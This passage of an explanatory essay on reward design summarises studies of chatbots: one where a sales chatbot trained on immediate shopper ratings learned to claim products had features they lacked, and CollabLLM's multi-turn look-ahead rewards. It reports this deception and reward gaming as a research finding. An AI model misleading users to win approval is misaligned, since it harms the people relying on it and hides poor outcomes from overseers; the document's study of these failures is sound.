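They scored the shopper's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 800 when 600 would have been enough scores 0.75.

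As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and real benefit rose together.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who chose among products in ten shopping scenarios. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5, once before and once after learning whether any purchase had met their needs.

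| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

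Ratings were equally frequent in both versions, so frequency can't explain the difference. The later rating was better because the rater had learned the television's resolution by then, so the result doesn't show that delay alone helps. If the rater had waited a month without learning it, lying would still have raised the chatbot's rating.

This result is in tension with the advice behind MONA, which is to avoid basing approval on results because an agent may learn to manipulate them. Liang and colleagues found that approval based on forecasts can also go wrong if the rater's forecast depends on what the chatbot says. Their remedy, hindsight ratings, works partly because the chatbot can't change the simulated product after the sale. In a task where an agent could influence how its results look, hindsight ratings might reward the plans that MONA is designed to block.

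### Rewarding the next reply or the whole conversation

An assistant may also answer without first asking what the user wants. Someone who asks for an article about optimism may have a particular tone in mind, and a question about it could save several rounds of corrections. But a rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a finished draft to a question.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to consider the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of these simulated conversations. The score combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

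The researchers compared look-aheads of one, two and three turns with a version that scored only the immediate reply in the same way. On a document-writing task, looking ahead produced documents closer to the target, shorter conversations and higher ratings for interactivity. Longer look-aheads generally did better. Every version gave one reward per reply, so, as at Spotify, the longer view helped without making rewards less frequent.

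Their headline results are less informative about horizons. Averaged over writing, coding and mathematics, the trained models did 18.5% better at the tasks than the best baseline and scored 46.3% higher for interactivity. The baselines were the original model and the same model with instructions to ask questions. Neither was trained further, so the gains include any improvement that further training of any kind would have produced. The training also directly rewarded engaging conversation, so the rise in interactivity is unsurprising.

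In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with the help of an assistant. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than people using a model without this training. The time saved suggests that the trained model didn't earn higher ratings merely by prolonging conversations. However, the reward covered at most three turns ahead in the comparison of horizons, and people used the assistant for only one writing task. Testing OpenAI's concern about how people's use of an assistant develops over weeks or months would require a much longer study.
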